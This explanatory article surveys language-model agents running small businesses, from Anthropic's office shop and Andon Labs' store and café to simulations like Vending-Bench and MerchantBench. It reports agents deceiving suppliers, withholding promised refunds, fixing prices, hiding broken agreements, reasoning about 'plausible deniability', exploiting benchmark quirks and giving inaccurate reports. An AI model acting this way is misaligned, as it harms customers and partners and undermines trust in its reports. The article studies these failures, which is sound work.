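# Language-Model Agents Running Real Small Businesses and What Their Failures Show

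## What does it mean for a language model to run a business?

Since 2025, a handful of companies have put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in charge of small businesses with real goods, money and customers. The businesses include snack shops in offices, a boutique in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several online ventures. Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up founded in 2023, has been involved in most of the best-known ones. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), the start-up wants to test AI systems with "real tools and real money" because it expects AI to run whole organisations one day. These businesses are live trials, unlike simulations, where the customers and money exist only in software.

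### A working day

An early live trial took place in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The shop was a small refrigerator with some stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The model Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, managed the shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the setup in enough detail to follow a day's work.

An employee asks on Slack, the office messaging service, whether the shop could stock Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. Claudius searches the web and quickly finds two sellers of Dutch products. Both of these events happened, but the steps that follow describe the shop's ordinary routine, not the recorded history of this order.

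Claudius emails a wholesaler and orders a small batch because, according to its instructions, each slot in the machine holds only about ten products. It picks a selling price and enters it in the checkout system. It can't handle physical goods, so it emails Andon Labs, whose employees come to the office and restock the shelves for an hourly fee but answer questions for free. Last, it writes itself a note with the shop's current balance and expected incoming cash, and the next morning it gets a request for a different product.

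The customers and drinks were real, but part of the setup was staged. The email tool could not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making that apparent to Claudius.

### How the agent works

A language model on its own can only read text and produce more text. It cannot look up a price or send an email, so programmers connect it to tools, which are pieces of software it operates by writing commands in a fixed format. A surrounding program recognises each command, carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next output, which may be another command or a reply to a customer. An agent, as the term is used here, is a language model working in this loop. Handling the chocolate milk takes at least five turns of the loop: the search, the order, the price, the restocking request and the note.

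At each turn, a model can use information about the business only if it is in the text the model reads, and that text has a maximum length, called the context window. A few weeks of customer messages, search results and order confirmations will not fit, so Anthropic gave Claudius tools for taking notes. The agent has to open a note to read it, so a note helps only if the agent wrote down the right thing and later thinks to look. A human shopkeeper who ordered thirty cartons yesterday will usually remember doing so, but an agent may have to record the order and look it up later, and it can fail to do either.

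Scaffolding is the prompts, tools, notes, records and procedures that people build around a model so that it can do a job. The most basic piece is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions. Under its prompt, Claudius owned a vending machine, was to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent in charge of the Stockholm café, which Andon Labs named Mona, started with little more. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details by itself.

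Scaffolding can be much more elaborate. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase of the office trial, for which the company added a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory record that always showed what the shop had paid for each item. The company also required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added two other agents, one acting as chief executive and the other designing merchandise. Andon Labs later used a similar arrangement for its store and café. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics.

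A failure can start in the model or in the scaffolding, and it is often hard to tell which. An agent that sells below cost may have no record of the cost, which is a scaffolding problem, or it may see the cost and sell anyway, which is a model problem. In the second phase, Anthropic changed the scaffolding and also replaced the model, first with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then with Sonnet 4.5, so comparing the two phases does not by itself show how much each change contributed.

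None of the steps in the working day is difficult. Language models could search for a supplier or draft an email well before anyone gave them a shop. The hard part is keeping the steps consistent over weeks. The price has to reflect what the shop paid, the next order has to account for what is already on its way, and the shop still has to keep on Friday a promise it made to a customer on Monday. Andon Labs built its tests around long-term coherence, the ability to keep decisions consistent with one's goals, records and earlier commitments over long periods. Its *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year in which a model manages a vending business. The rationale is that models will soon manage entire businesses and will have to stay coherent over very long periods to do so. A business suits this test because a lapse in coherence tends to show up eventually in the bank balance.

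### What people still do

In these trials, "running" a business roughly means making its day-to-day decisions. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents decide what to stock and when, how much to charge and which suppliers to use. Andon Labs employees may help with ordering and physical work for a fee when an agent asks. They also handled refunds by hand and had some control over outgoing messages. For example, a human reviewer stopped one agent's email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposing to license algorithms for resale.

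The trials differ most in whether the agent can make payments itself. In the second phase at Anthropic, the company withheld access to a payment interface from Claudius so that a human would check every purchase. In San Francisco, Andon Labs let an agent named Luna use the company's credit card to create a shop, Andon Market. SFist (2026) reports that Andon Labs itself signed the three-year lease.

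A shop with staff also divides work between the agent and its human employees. Luna handles hiring, inventory, pricing and dealings with vendors, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna chose whom to hire, but Lichtenberg notes that Andon Labs is the formal employer and guarantees the workers' pay. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker who was often late, humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026).

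Mona's position in Stockholm was similar. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that Mona received a lease and some starting capital once the premises were ready to hand over. It then applied for permits, wrote the menu, found suppliers, interviewed job applicants by phone and hired two people to make the coffee.

Running a business online removes most of the physical work. In a trial that began in November 2026, three models each started five businesses from nothing. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business received a US bank account, a debit card, a payment service, web hosting, a browser, email and the ability to start sub-agents. The rules allowed no human help, but the agents could still request it and passed some tasks to a person. This trial also gave the agents the widest choice. Each model had to start by coming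 up with its own business idea, according to *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs' official page for the trial.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told *Fortune* editor Kristin Stoller that AI agents now run real businesses without any human decision-maker, Lichtenberg reports. That seems broadly fair for the daily choices of a store or café, but people decided to open the café, found the premises, fixed the budget and set the goal. In several trials, they also kept a veto over payments, emails or dismissals.

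### The main ventures

The ventures below differ in size and in how much control the agent had. In one, Claudius ran a vending machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where its customers were reporters instead of Anthropic staff. The agent again ordered the stock and set the prices (Retail Customer Experience, *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco*, 2026). The café's opening date comes from Business Today (2026).

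| Venture | Place | Model | Start | Budget | What the agent controlled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Anthropic, San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | By March 2025 | A starting balance | Stock, prices, reordering, replies to customers | Anthropic |
| Office shop, second phase | San Francisco, New York, London | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Later in 2025 | – | The same, plus custom merchandise | Anthropic |
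| Newsroom machine | *The Wall Street Journal* | Claude | By December 2025 | – | Stock and prices | Retail Customer Experience |
| Andon Market (Luna) | San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | Under $100,000 | Hiring, stock, prices, vendors | SFist, Axios |
| Andon Café (Mona) | Stockholm | Google Gemini | April 18, 2026 | About $21,000 | Menu, prices, orders, permits, hiring | Business Today, Landymore |
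| Fifteen online businesses | Internet | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | November 30, 2026 | $1,000 each | Business idea, website, advertising, sales | Faisal |

### Three kinds of failure and the question they raise

The agents in these ventures did many things correctly, but their failures are more relevant here. Most of those failures fall into three categories.

- Drift is a gradual or sudden loss of long-term coherence. Luna, for example, forgot an attendance policy that it had written itself, as Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports.
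- A concession is a discount, refund, credit or gift that a customer obtains by persuasion and that harms the business. One office agent in Andon Labs' safety report offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1.
- An incoherent plan is one whose parts do not fit each other or the place where they are to happen. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the 120 eggs that Mona ordered for a café with no stove.

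Some failures fit under more than one heading. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, which looks like bad planning but may be a case of drift. Landymore reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected Mona's earlier orders had dropped out of its context window.

There are three readings of what such failures show about strategic agency, the ability to pursue a goal over a long time through plans, resources and other people. On the immaturity reading, the failures come from weak models and poor scaffolding and will fade as both improve. On the situated-limit reading, they come from acting at a distance. Mona knew the café only through messages and records, and competent action may depend on continually responding to local circumstances that no plan fully specifies, a view associated with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. On the training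 reading, many of the failures arise because developers train models to please the people they talk to.

These readings lead to different predictions, which the trials can at least begin to test. If immaturity explains all three kinds of failure, they should all become less common as models and tools improve. If distance is the cause, mistakes like the one with the eggs should persist even in agents that no longer forget their orders or give in to customers. If training is the cause, concessions could persist despite large gains in general ability, then fall quickly once a developer trains a model to hold its price.

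## How well do agents run a simulated vending business?

Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, published a simulated vending business in February 2025, about the time the office shop at Anthropic opened. Researchers can run a simulation many times from the same starting position to compare models and see how much a result depends on luck, which is not easy with a single real shop.

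*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses a vending business because each task in it is simple. A model that still ruins the business has probably failed to stay coherent over time.

### How Vending-Bench works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate one machine with twelve slots. A typical round of business has five steps:

1. The agent searches the web for popular products and for wholesalers near its address.
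2. It emails the wholesalers. If an address belongs to a real company, the OpenAI model GPT-4o writes a reply in that company's name, using information about it from the web.
3. To place an order, the agent emails the product names, quantities, delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods reach its storage a few days later, and an email announces their arrival.
4. The agent instructs a sub-agent, which stands in for a human worker, to stock the machine, set the prices and collect the cash.
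5. Each morning the agent receives a list of what customers bought and a notice of any new email.

Each tool use moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours. The agent can also skip to the next day.

Once a day, a formula calculates how many units of each product the machine sells, without simulating individual customers. GPT-4o first gives each product a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. The program lowers sales if the agent charges more than the reference price and raises them if it charges less. It then adjusts for the day of the week, the month and the weather, raises sales if there is a good variety of products, and cuts them by up to half if there are too many options. Last, it adds some random noise and caps sales at the machine's stock.

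Keeping the machine stocked matters most in such a business, as an invented example shows. Suppose the machine sells six cans of soda a day at $2.00 each, and the agent bought them at $1.20. The daily margin is $4.80, which leaves $2.80 in profit after the $2 fee. If the agent forgets to reorder and the machine is empty for ten days, the business loses $48 of margin, or about seventeen days of normal profit.

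A slightly wrong price costs much less than running out of stock. If a 10% price increase cuts sales by 15%, charging $2.20 would raise the daily margin from $4.80 to $5.10. An agent that never discovers this loses 30 cents a day, so it would take 160 days to lose as much as it would in ten days without stock.

In most of the experiments, the model is deliberately limited to the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of a word). For anything older, it has a scratchpad for notes, a store for labelled facts such as a supplier's address, and a database it can search by meaning.

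A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is the sum of its cash, the cash still in the machine, and the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, and most runs took five to ten hours of real time.

### The 2025 scores

The table gives some of the original results, which are now mainly of historical interest.

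| Model or person | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one person, one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

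Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee, so an agent that did nothing would lose only the fees. Four of the nine models tested, including GPT-4o, finished with less than $500 on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better, but its results varied widely. Its net worth rose in only three of five runs, and in the worst run it sold nothing and lost $24, equal to twelve daily fees.

Most of the bad runs began when the agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. The agent then could not stock the machine, and it pursued the wrong explanation instead of waiting a few hours.

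Even Sonnet's best run was less impressive than its score suggests. Much of the agent's wealth was in unsold goods, because it kept ordering new products when it could have restocked from storage. A different run was the only one in which Sonnet ended with more cash than it started with.

The human baseline comes from one person, who played for five hours through a chat interface with no prior knowledge of the task. Runs also differed in length because of the limit on messages. The human's run covered 67 simulated days, while o3-mini's, the longest, reached 222. These results therefore don't show that Sonnet was better than people at this job. Backlund and Petersson expected humans to be more consistent than the models, but their evidence was weak. The participant estimated that going bankrupt would be very unlikely, however often they played.

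### A longer and harder version

In November 2025, Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2. The agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but every run now lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. The score is the money the agent has at the end, and unsold stock no longer counts.

The business is also less orderly. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, some suppliers ask unreasonable prices or use bait-and-switch tactics, so the agent has to negotiate and compare offers. Deliveries arrive late, suppliers go out of business, and customers ask for refunds. The agent has more help too, with a context window of about 69,000 tokens and tools for notes and reminders. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

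Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 over the simulated year, or about $170 a day. This suggests how far current scores could rise, but it is weaker evidence than actual results from a group of human players would be.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record of $5,478 until February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,017, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. That was 46% more, but only about 13% of what a good strategy was estimated to reach.

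*Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Andon Labs as saying that the best models no longer struggle with long-term coherence in this test. Opus 4.6 did better because it negotiated well, adjusted its prices and built a good network of suppliers. It was also the first model Andon Labs had seen check its own notes to find out which suppliers were good. In the 2025 test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries but never reread them.

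Scores have not risen with every new model. Claude Opus 4.7 set the record in the spring of 2026, but its successor, Opus 4.8, scored lower in May. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests one likely cause is that the scaffolding had to compress Opus 4.8's history more than twice as often, because at its maximum reasoning setting the model produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7. In June, Claude Fable 5 also scored well below Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting.

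The highest score reported since then is an average of $11,182, which Claude Opus 5 reached in a test Andon Labs published at the end of July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes it as a record, but places it in Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of the test, where several agents run machines at the same location. The score is about 18% of the $63,000 estimate, but the comparison is loose because an agent with rivals faces a different problem from one without them.

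Later scores are harder to find, partly because developers do not always include the benchmark in their system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, published in June, has a section on Vending-Bench, but its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, lists no such section. The August reports also predate the trial of fifteen online businesses, and the Opus 5 test included none of the three models in that trial.

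### What high-scoring models did to win

A bank balance does not show how the agent earned the money. Andon Labs examined Opus 4.6's record run in February 2026 and found that the model had lied to customers and suppliers and colluded with rivals. Andon Labs had instructed the model in its system prompt to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year of operation, but had not instructed it to deceive anyone.

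Opus 4.6 promised customers refunds and then did not pay them. Inc. reports that the model offered one customer $3.50 but, after thinking it over, decided not to send the money. Claude World, a website that summarised Andon Labs' findings, quotes the model's review of its year, which lists "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy that saved hundreds of dollars. Those savings were a small part of its profit of roughly $7,500.

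Its lies to suppliers may have been worth more. It told one supplier that it was "a loyal customer ordering 500+ units monthly exclusively from you", although it had also bought from competitors and later placed only one more order with that supplier. The supplier cut its prices by 40%. Claude World reports that the model also invented competing quotes for chips to push prices down.

In the Arena, each agent has its own machine and balance, and the agents can email and trade with each other. Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals, including Gemini 3 Pro and the older Claude Opus 4.5, to fix prices, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. According to Futurism, the model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied it several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

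Later results do not fit the explanation that models score well because they cheat. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April 2026 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes this description to Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, so he had an interest in the comparison. Independent evidence comes from Fable 5, which schemed more than its opponents and still lost.

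Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. In five runs, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance could explain part of the difference. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share about coordinating prices was more than twice as large.

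Fable 5's written reasoning was more troubling than its results. It ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect, regardless of how harmful it is, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

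Opus 5 scored high and behaved similarly. It competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The three agents ran vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and emailed each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and then sold below it. Over the test, Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two, and Kimi K3 one.

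The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke one agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week while both competitors undercut Kimi K3's prices. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being told to, offering rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It ignored complaints that should have led to refunds but, unlike Opus 4.6, did not falsely promise any.

These findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which describes the model as the company's most aligned to date on an automated audit of behaviour. Both results could be correct, because the audit covers many kinds of situation, whereas the Arena tests the model only when it has rivals and a single financial goal.

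People disagree about how much this conduct predicts behaviour in real businesses. Players lie in board games such as Diplomacy without being dishonest elsewhere, and a model that recognises a simulation might be doing the same. Petersson replied, according to TechFeed, that nobody has established that models separate a benchmark from real operations as reliably as people separate a video game from life. That seems right. The runs show that several models will deceive others when a prompt rewards only money, but not how often the same models would deceive real suppliers.

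### MerchantBench

Vending-Bench involves one machine and a modest range of products. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a much larger problem, running a simulated online shop for a year. The researchers, many of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, built the simulation from records of 98,843 real products on the company's wholesale marketplace, including a year of daily demand for each.

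The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the shop immediately buys it from a supplier, who ships it. The shop receives the customer's payment only after delivery and a further delay, so a large number of orders can use up its cash. Fifty orders costing the shop 40 yuan each would use up the starting balance of 2,000 yuan before any payment arrived. Refunds, late shipments and bad reviews also appear long after the decisions that caused them, and they can lower the shop's rating.

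Shi and colleagues calculate the expected number of orders for a product in a given hour roughly as follows:

Orders = daily demand × share of demand in that hour × rating factor × exposure × (price ÷ reference price)^(−elasticity)

If the elasticity is 2, for instance, a price 10% above the reference reduces orders by about 17%. Exposure, or how visible a product is in the shop, rises after the agent first lists the product and then declines with age. An agent that finds a few good products and leaves them alone will therefore lose sales.

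The agent can have up to 50 products on sale and can act twice a day, using 26 tools. Shi and colleagues tested eight models with two kinds of scaffolding. ReAct is a minimal loop that gives the model little beyond the shop's tools, while Hermes adds planning, memory and the ability to run code. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 48 simulated years. For comparison, a simple program with fixed rules also ran the shop, as did three people with no experience of online selling.

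| Operator | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Orders | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, mean | 217.6 | 9,442 | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes | 59.5 | 1,929 | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes | 52.9 | 3,251 | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct | 40.9 | 996 | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with Hermes | 35.6 | 1,808 | 39.9% |
| Fixed rules | 24.5 | 1,605 | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ReAct | 6.6 | 450 | 41.9% |

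The best combination earned 27.3% of what the human novices did. Six of the sixteen combinations did worse than the fixed rules, which only removed inactive or troubled products each day and filled the empty places from a market report.

The people won by selling far more than the models. Their profit margin was lower than that of most models, and they paid more in fines than any model. They also kept working throughout the year, while many models gradually stopped. The share of decision periods in which Qwen3.7-Max took effective action fell from 68% in the first quarter to 23% in the last with ReAct, and from 62% to 37% with Hermes. But activity alone was not enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol used its tools more than 7,000 times with ReAct, almost as often as the people did, and ended with less than a fifth of their assets.

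Shi and colleagues distinguish between agents that stopped attending to the shop and agents that stayed active but lost track of the goal or failed to change a bad policy. In one run of the first kind, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. In a run of the second kind, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. It cut the number of products on sale from 47 to three, although demand for each product was independent of the rest.

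On average, agents using the Hermes scaffold ended with 53% more than agents using the ReAct scaffold, and seven of the eight models improved. Qwen3.7-Max improved by 188%, but its three Hermes runs varied so much that the exact figure is unreliable. The human baseline is also small, with only three novices, but the gap is so large that unusual talent probably doesn't explain all of it.

MerchantBench qualifies Andon Labs' view that the best models no longer struggle with coherence. They may stay coherent when running one vending machine but not when running a shop that needs constant renewal. The two tests used different models, which could also explain part of the difference.

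A third simulation, *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), gives a more favourable picture of the same generation of models. Eighteen models each ran an online shop for a simulated year, five times. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ending with roughly fourteen times its starting money, but it ranked sixteenth at avoiding fraud. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. Two of GPT-5.5's shops failed as early as day 17, before receiving any revenue.

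### What a simulation leaves out

The largest omission is customers who press for concessions. The original Vending-Bench models customers with a formula, so none of them ask for a discount, claim that a colleague got a better deal or invent a story to get a free drink. Vending-Bench 2 adds refund requests, but these fall far short of the constant bargaining in an office chat. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent resists such pressure. Opus 4.6 withheld refunds from simulated customers, whereas agents in live trials have often given too much away. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the models, the prompts or the customers.

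Simulated suppliers are also a problem. When a language model plays the wholesaler, as in Vending-Bench, a persuasive email may win a discount that a real company would refuse. *E-Commerce Bench* avoids this by using fixed rules to make every pricing decision and a language model only to put those decisions into dialogue.

Physical work is also much simpler than in a real shop. The sub-agent in Vending-Bench stocks the machine on request and never encounters a broken refrigerator, a blocked delivery entrance or an absent worker. The newer benchmark *AutoVend* (2026) fills part of this gap by covering several vending sites and the work done at each one. Neither benchmark requires the agent to notice something that nobody has recorded. The designers decide in advance which facts about the business exist, and the agent can learn the important ones through its tools or infer them from sales.

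For this reason, simulations are much better at revealing drift than plans that don't suit a particular location. An agent that forgets an order will run out of stock in a simulation or a real business. But the mistake with the eggs in Stockholm depended on the café having no stove, and a simulated café would lack a stove only if its designers had thought of that detail.

Finally, a simulated market follows fixed rules, which an agent can learn. Andon Labs, quoted by thezvi, reported that Opus 4.6 discovered quirks in how Vending-Bench calculates sales and adapted its strategy to them. Learning how customers behave is a legitimate business skill, but some of what the model learned may apply only to the simulation's sales formula.

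## What happened when Claude ran a shop in Anthropic's offices?

Andon Labs built the office shop from its own simulation, Vending-Bench. Its founders told the podcast Latent Space in June 2026 that the first version took about three days, because they kept almost all of the code and replaced only the simulated parts, such as the sales formula. They expected the agent to watch which snacks sold, reorder the popular ones and try a few new ones. They had not designed the shop to take special orders, but Anthropic's employees began asking for odd items over Slack, and those requests became the main attraction.

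Anthropic wanted to find out whether a model could work for days or weeks without human help, because how long models can work alone limits how useful they are to the economy.

### The first phase

Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the shop for about a month in the spring of 2025. Because Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler, the trial provides little evidence of how well Claudius would have negotiated with real companies.

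Claudius did some parts of the job well. It found suppliers for many specialty items. When an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted one too, and Claudius started a line of what it called "specialty metal items". Another employee suggested taking pre-orders, and Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service for them. This was sensible, since ordering only what customers have requested reduces unsold stock. Both ideas came from customers, however. Claudius also refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, although employees tried to get it to misbehave from the start.

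Claudius's commercial judgement was much worse. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. The sale would have made a profit of $85 before shipping, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. It knew about the offer and could have looked up the price with its search tool, so a lack of information or tools doesn't explain this mistake well.

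The shop lost the most money on metal cubes. Claudius quoted prices for them without doing any research, and some of those prices were below cost. The shop's net worth fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large number of cubes and then sold them at a loss.

The shop took payments through Venmo, a US payment app, and for a time Claudius told customers to send their money to an account it had made up. This probably happened because language models can produce a plausible detail when the real one is missing from the text they are reading.

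Claudius rarely adjusted prices to demand. It raised a price for that reason only once, when it increased Sumo Citrus, a type of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It also sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free. The situated-limit reading could explain why an agent that knows the office only through messages missed the free refrigerator, but not why Claudius still changed nothing after a customer told it about the problem.

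Claudius also handed out discounts and free items, and for about a day it claimed to be human. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. But Anthropic expected better prompts and tools to fix many of the failures. It thought Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too quick to agree to requests. Petersson gave *Latent Space* a similar explanation. He had wanted an entrepreneur that would stock an unusual product only if, say, five other people also asked for it, but the model did what each customer requested.

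### What changed in the second phase

A better model alone was not enough. In August 2025, Andon Labs reported that its office machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 people, but none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. Claude Sonnet 4, the model Anthropic used at the start of its second phase, made several of the worst decisions in the report. The report covers several companies' offices and six models, so it is only a rough baseline for Anthropic's shop.

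For the second phase, Anthropic changed the instructions, the tools and the division of labour. It did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation. The table lists the main changes and the problem each seems best suited to fix.

| Change | What it provided | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | A history of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries | Poor memory of earlier dealings |
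| Visible purchase costs | The price the shop had paid for each item in stock | Selling stock at a loss |
| Web browser | Prices and delivery details from sellers' own sites | Weak research on suppliers |
| Payment links | A way to collect money before ordering | Customers who order and then don't pay |
| Required checks | A rule to research price and delivery time before quoting | Low prices and unrealistic delivery dates |
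| Merchandise agent | A separate agent to design and order custom goods | One agent handling too many kinds of work |

Claudius could also make forms for customer feedback. To handle many conversations at once, Andon Labs ran several copies of Claudius in parallel. Backlund told *Latent Space* that with about ten Slack threads open, a single agent had to keep jumping between unrelated orders, and customers got poor service. Each copy had the context for its own thread, and the copies shared some memory, so customers still seemed to be talking to one shopkeeper. A later experiment suggests why running several copies was necessary. In 2026, Andon Labs set up an agent called Vendo for about 25 *Fortune* journalists, and Lichtenberg reports that it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once.

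The merchandise agent, Clothius, took over requests for custom merchandise, which were among the most common. It had tools for placing an image on a shirt, hat or other object and ordering the result. Its most popular custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's branding. Many of its products made a decent profit, though it sold hats with the shop's own brand name very cheaply, and Anthropic could not explain why. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, which became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave logos itself.

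Anthropic thinks Clothius helped because its job was clearly separate from that of Claudius, which could concentrate on food and drinks. The other new agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, was less useful. It set goals such as selling 100 items in a week and sent Claudius enthusiastic progress reports. In one report, Cash gave revenue as $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. Cash also approved lenient treatment of customers far more often than it refused it, and Anthropic suspects the shop began to make money despite its chief executive.

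### Did the shop make money?

The shop often lost money early in the project, but losing weeks largely disappeared as the second phase went on. Anthropic added a second machine in San Francisco, then opened shops in New York and London because employees there felt left out. This expansion was a response to popular demand and is not itself evidence of commercial success. Anthropic jokingly acknowledged that the business was expanding abroad before it could reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

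The shop was profitable in its later weeks, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports, but it had not necessarily earned back its earlier losses. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, broadcast in November 2025, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, said that Claudius "has lost quite a bit of money". He blamed employees who kept scamming it, especially in the early days.

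Anthropic also does not say whether its profit figures include Andon Labs' labour or the cost of running the models. Those costs could be large for a business this small. Cash once congratulated Claudius on $408.75 of revenue, more than twice the target, so a few hours of paid human help could use up much of the margin on a good day.

Because the model and the scaffolding changed together, it is hard to say what caused the improvement. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if nothing else had changed.

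### Why the required checks helped

Anthropic ranks the required checks on prices and delivery dates among the changes with the most impact. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer a request immediately, with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, it had instructions to look up both before replying. Prices rose and waits became longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic judged the impact of the checks from watching the shop. It did not run the same model with and without them, which would have been better evidence.

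Requiring Claudius to look up an item's cost before quoting a price can prevent a loss. Suppose a customer asks for a metal cube that costs the shop $60 including delivery. Without any research, Claudius might quote a price that sounds reasonable, such as $45, and the shop would lose $15 if it honoured the quote. If Claudius had to look up the cost first, the $60 would be in the text it reads when choosing a price, and it might quote $75 instead.

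The visible purchase costs would not have prevented this loss, because they cover only goods the shop already owns, and the shop quotes prices for special orders before buying the items. To quote those prices, the agent needs both a tool that can find the cost and an instruction to use it every time. Claudius could already search the web in the first phase, but it quoted prices for cubes without doing so.

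Checks also make up for poor learning. A human shopkeeper who loses money on a cube will probably be more careful with the next one, but Claudius did not reliably learn from its mistakes. In the first phase, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes but resumed within days. A written procedure makes the agent apply the lesson to every request, even if it forgets the earlier loss. Anthropic sums this up as "bureaucracy matters" and compares the effect to the institutional memory that checklists give human organisations.

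Cash sent messages urging Claudius to perform better, but most contained no new facts about what a product cost or when it would arrive. The checks supplied those facts, which may be why they worked better than Cash's messages.

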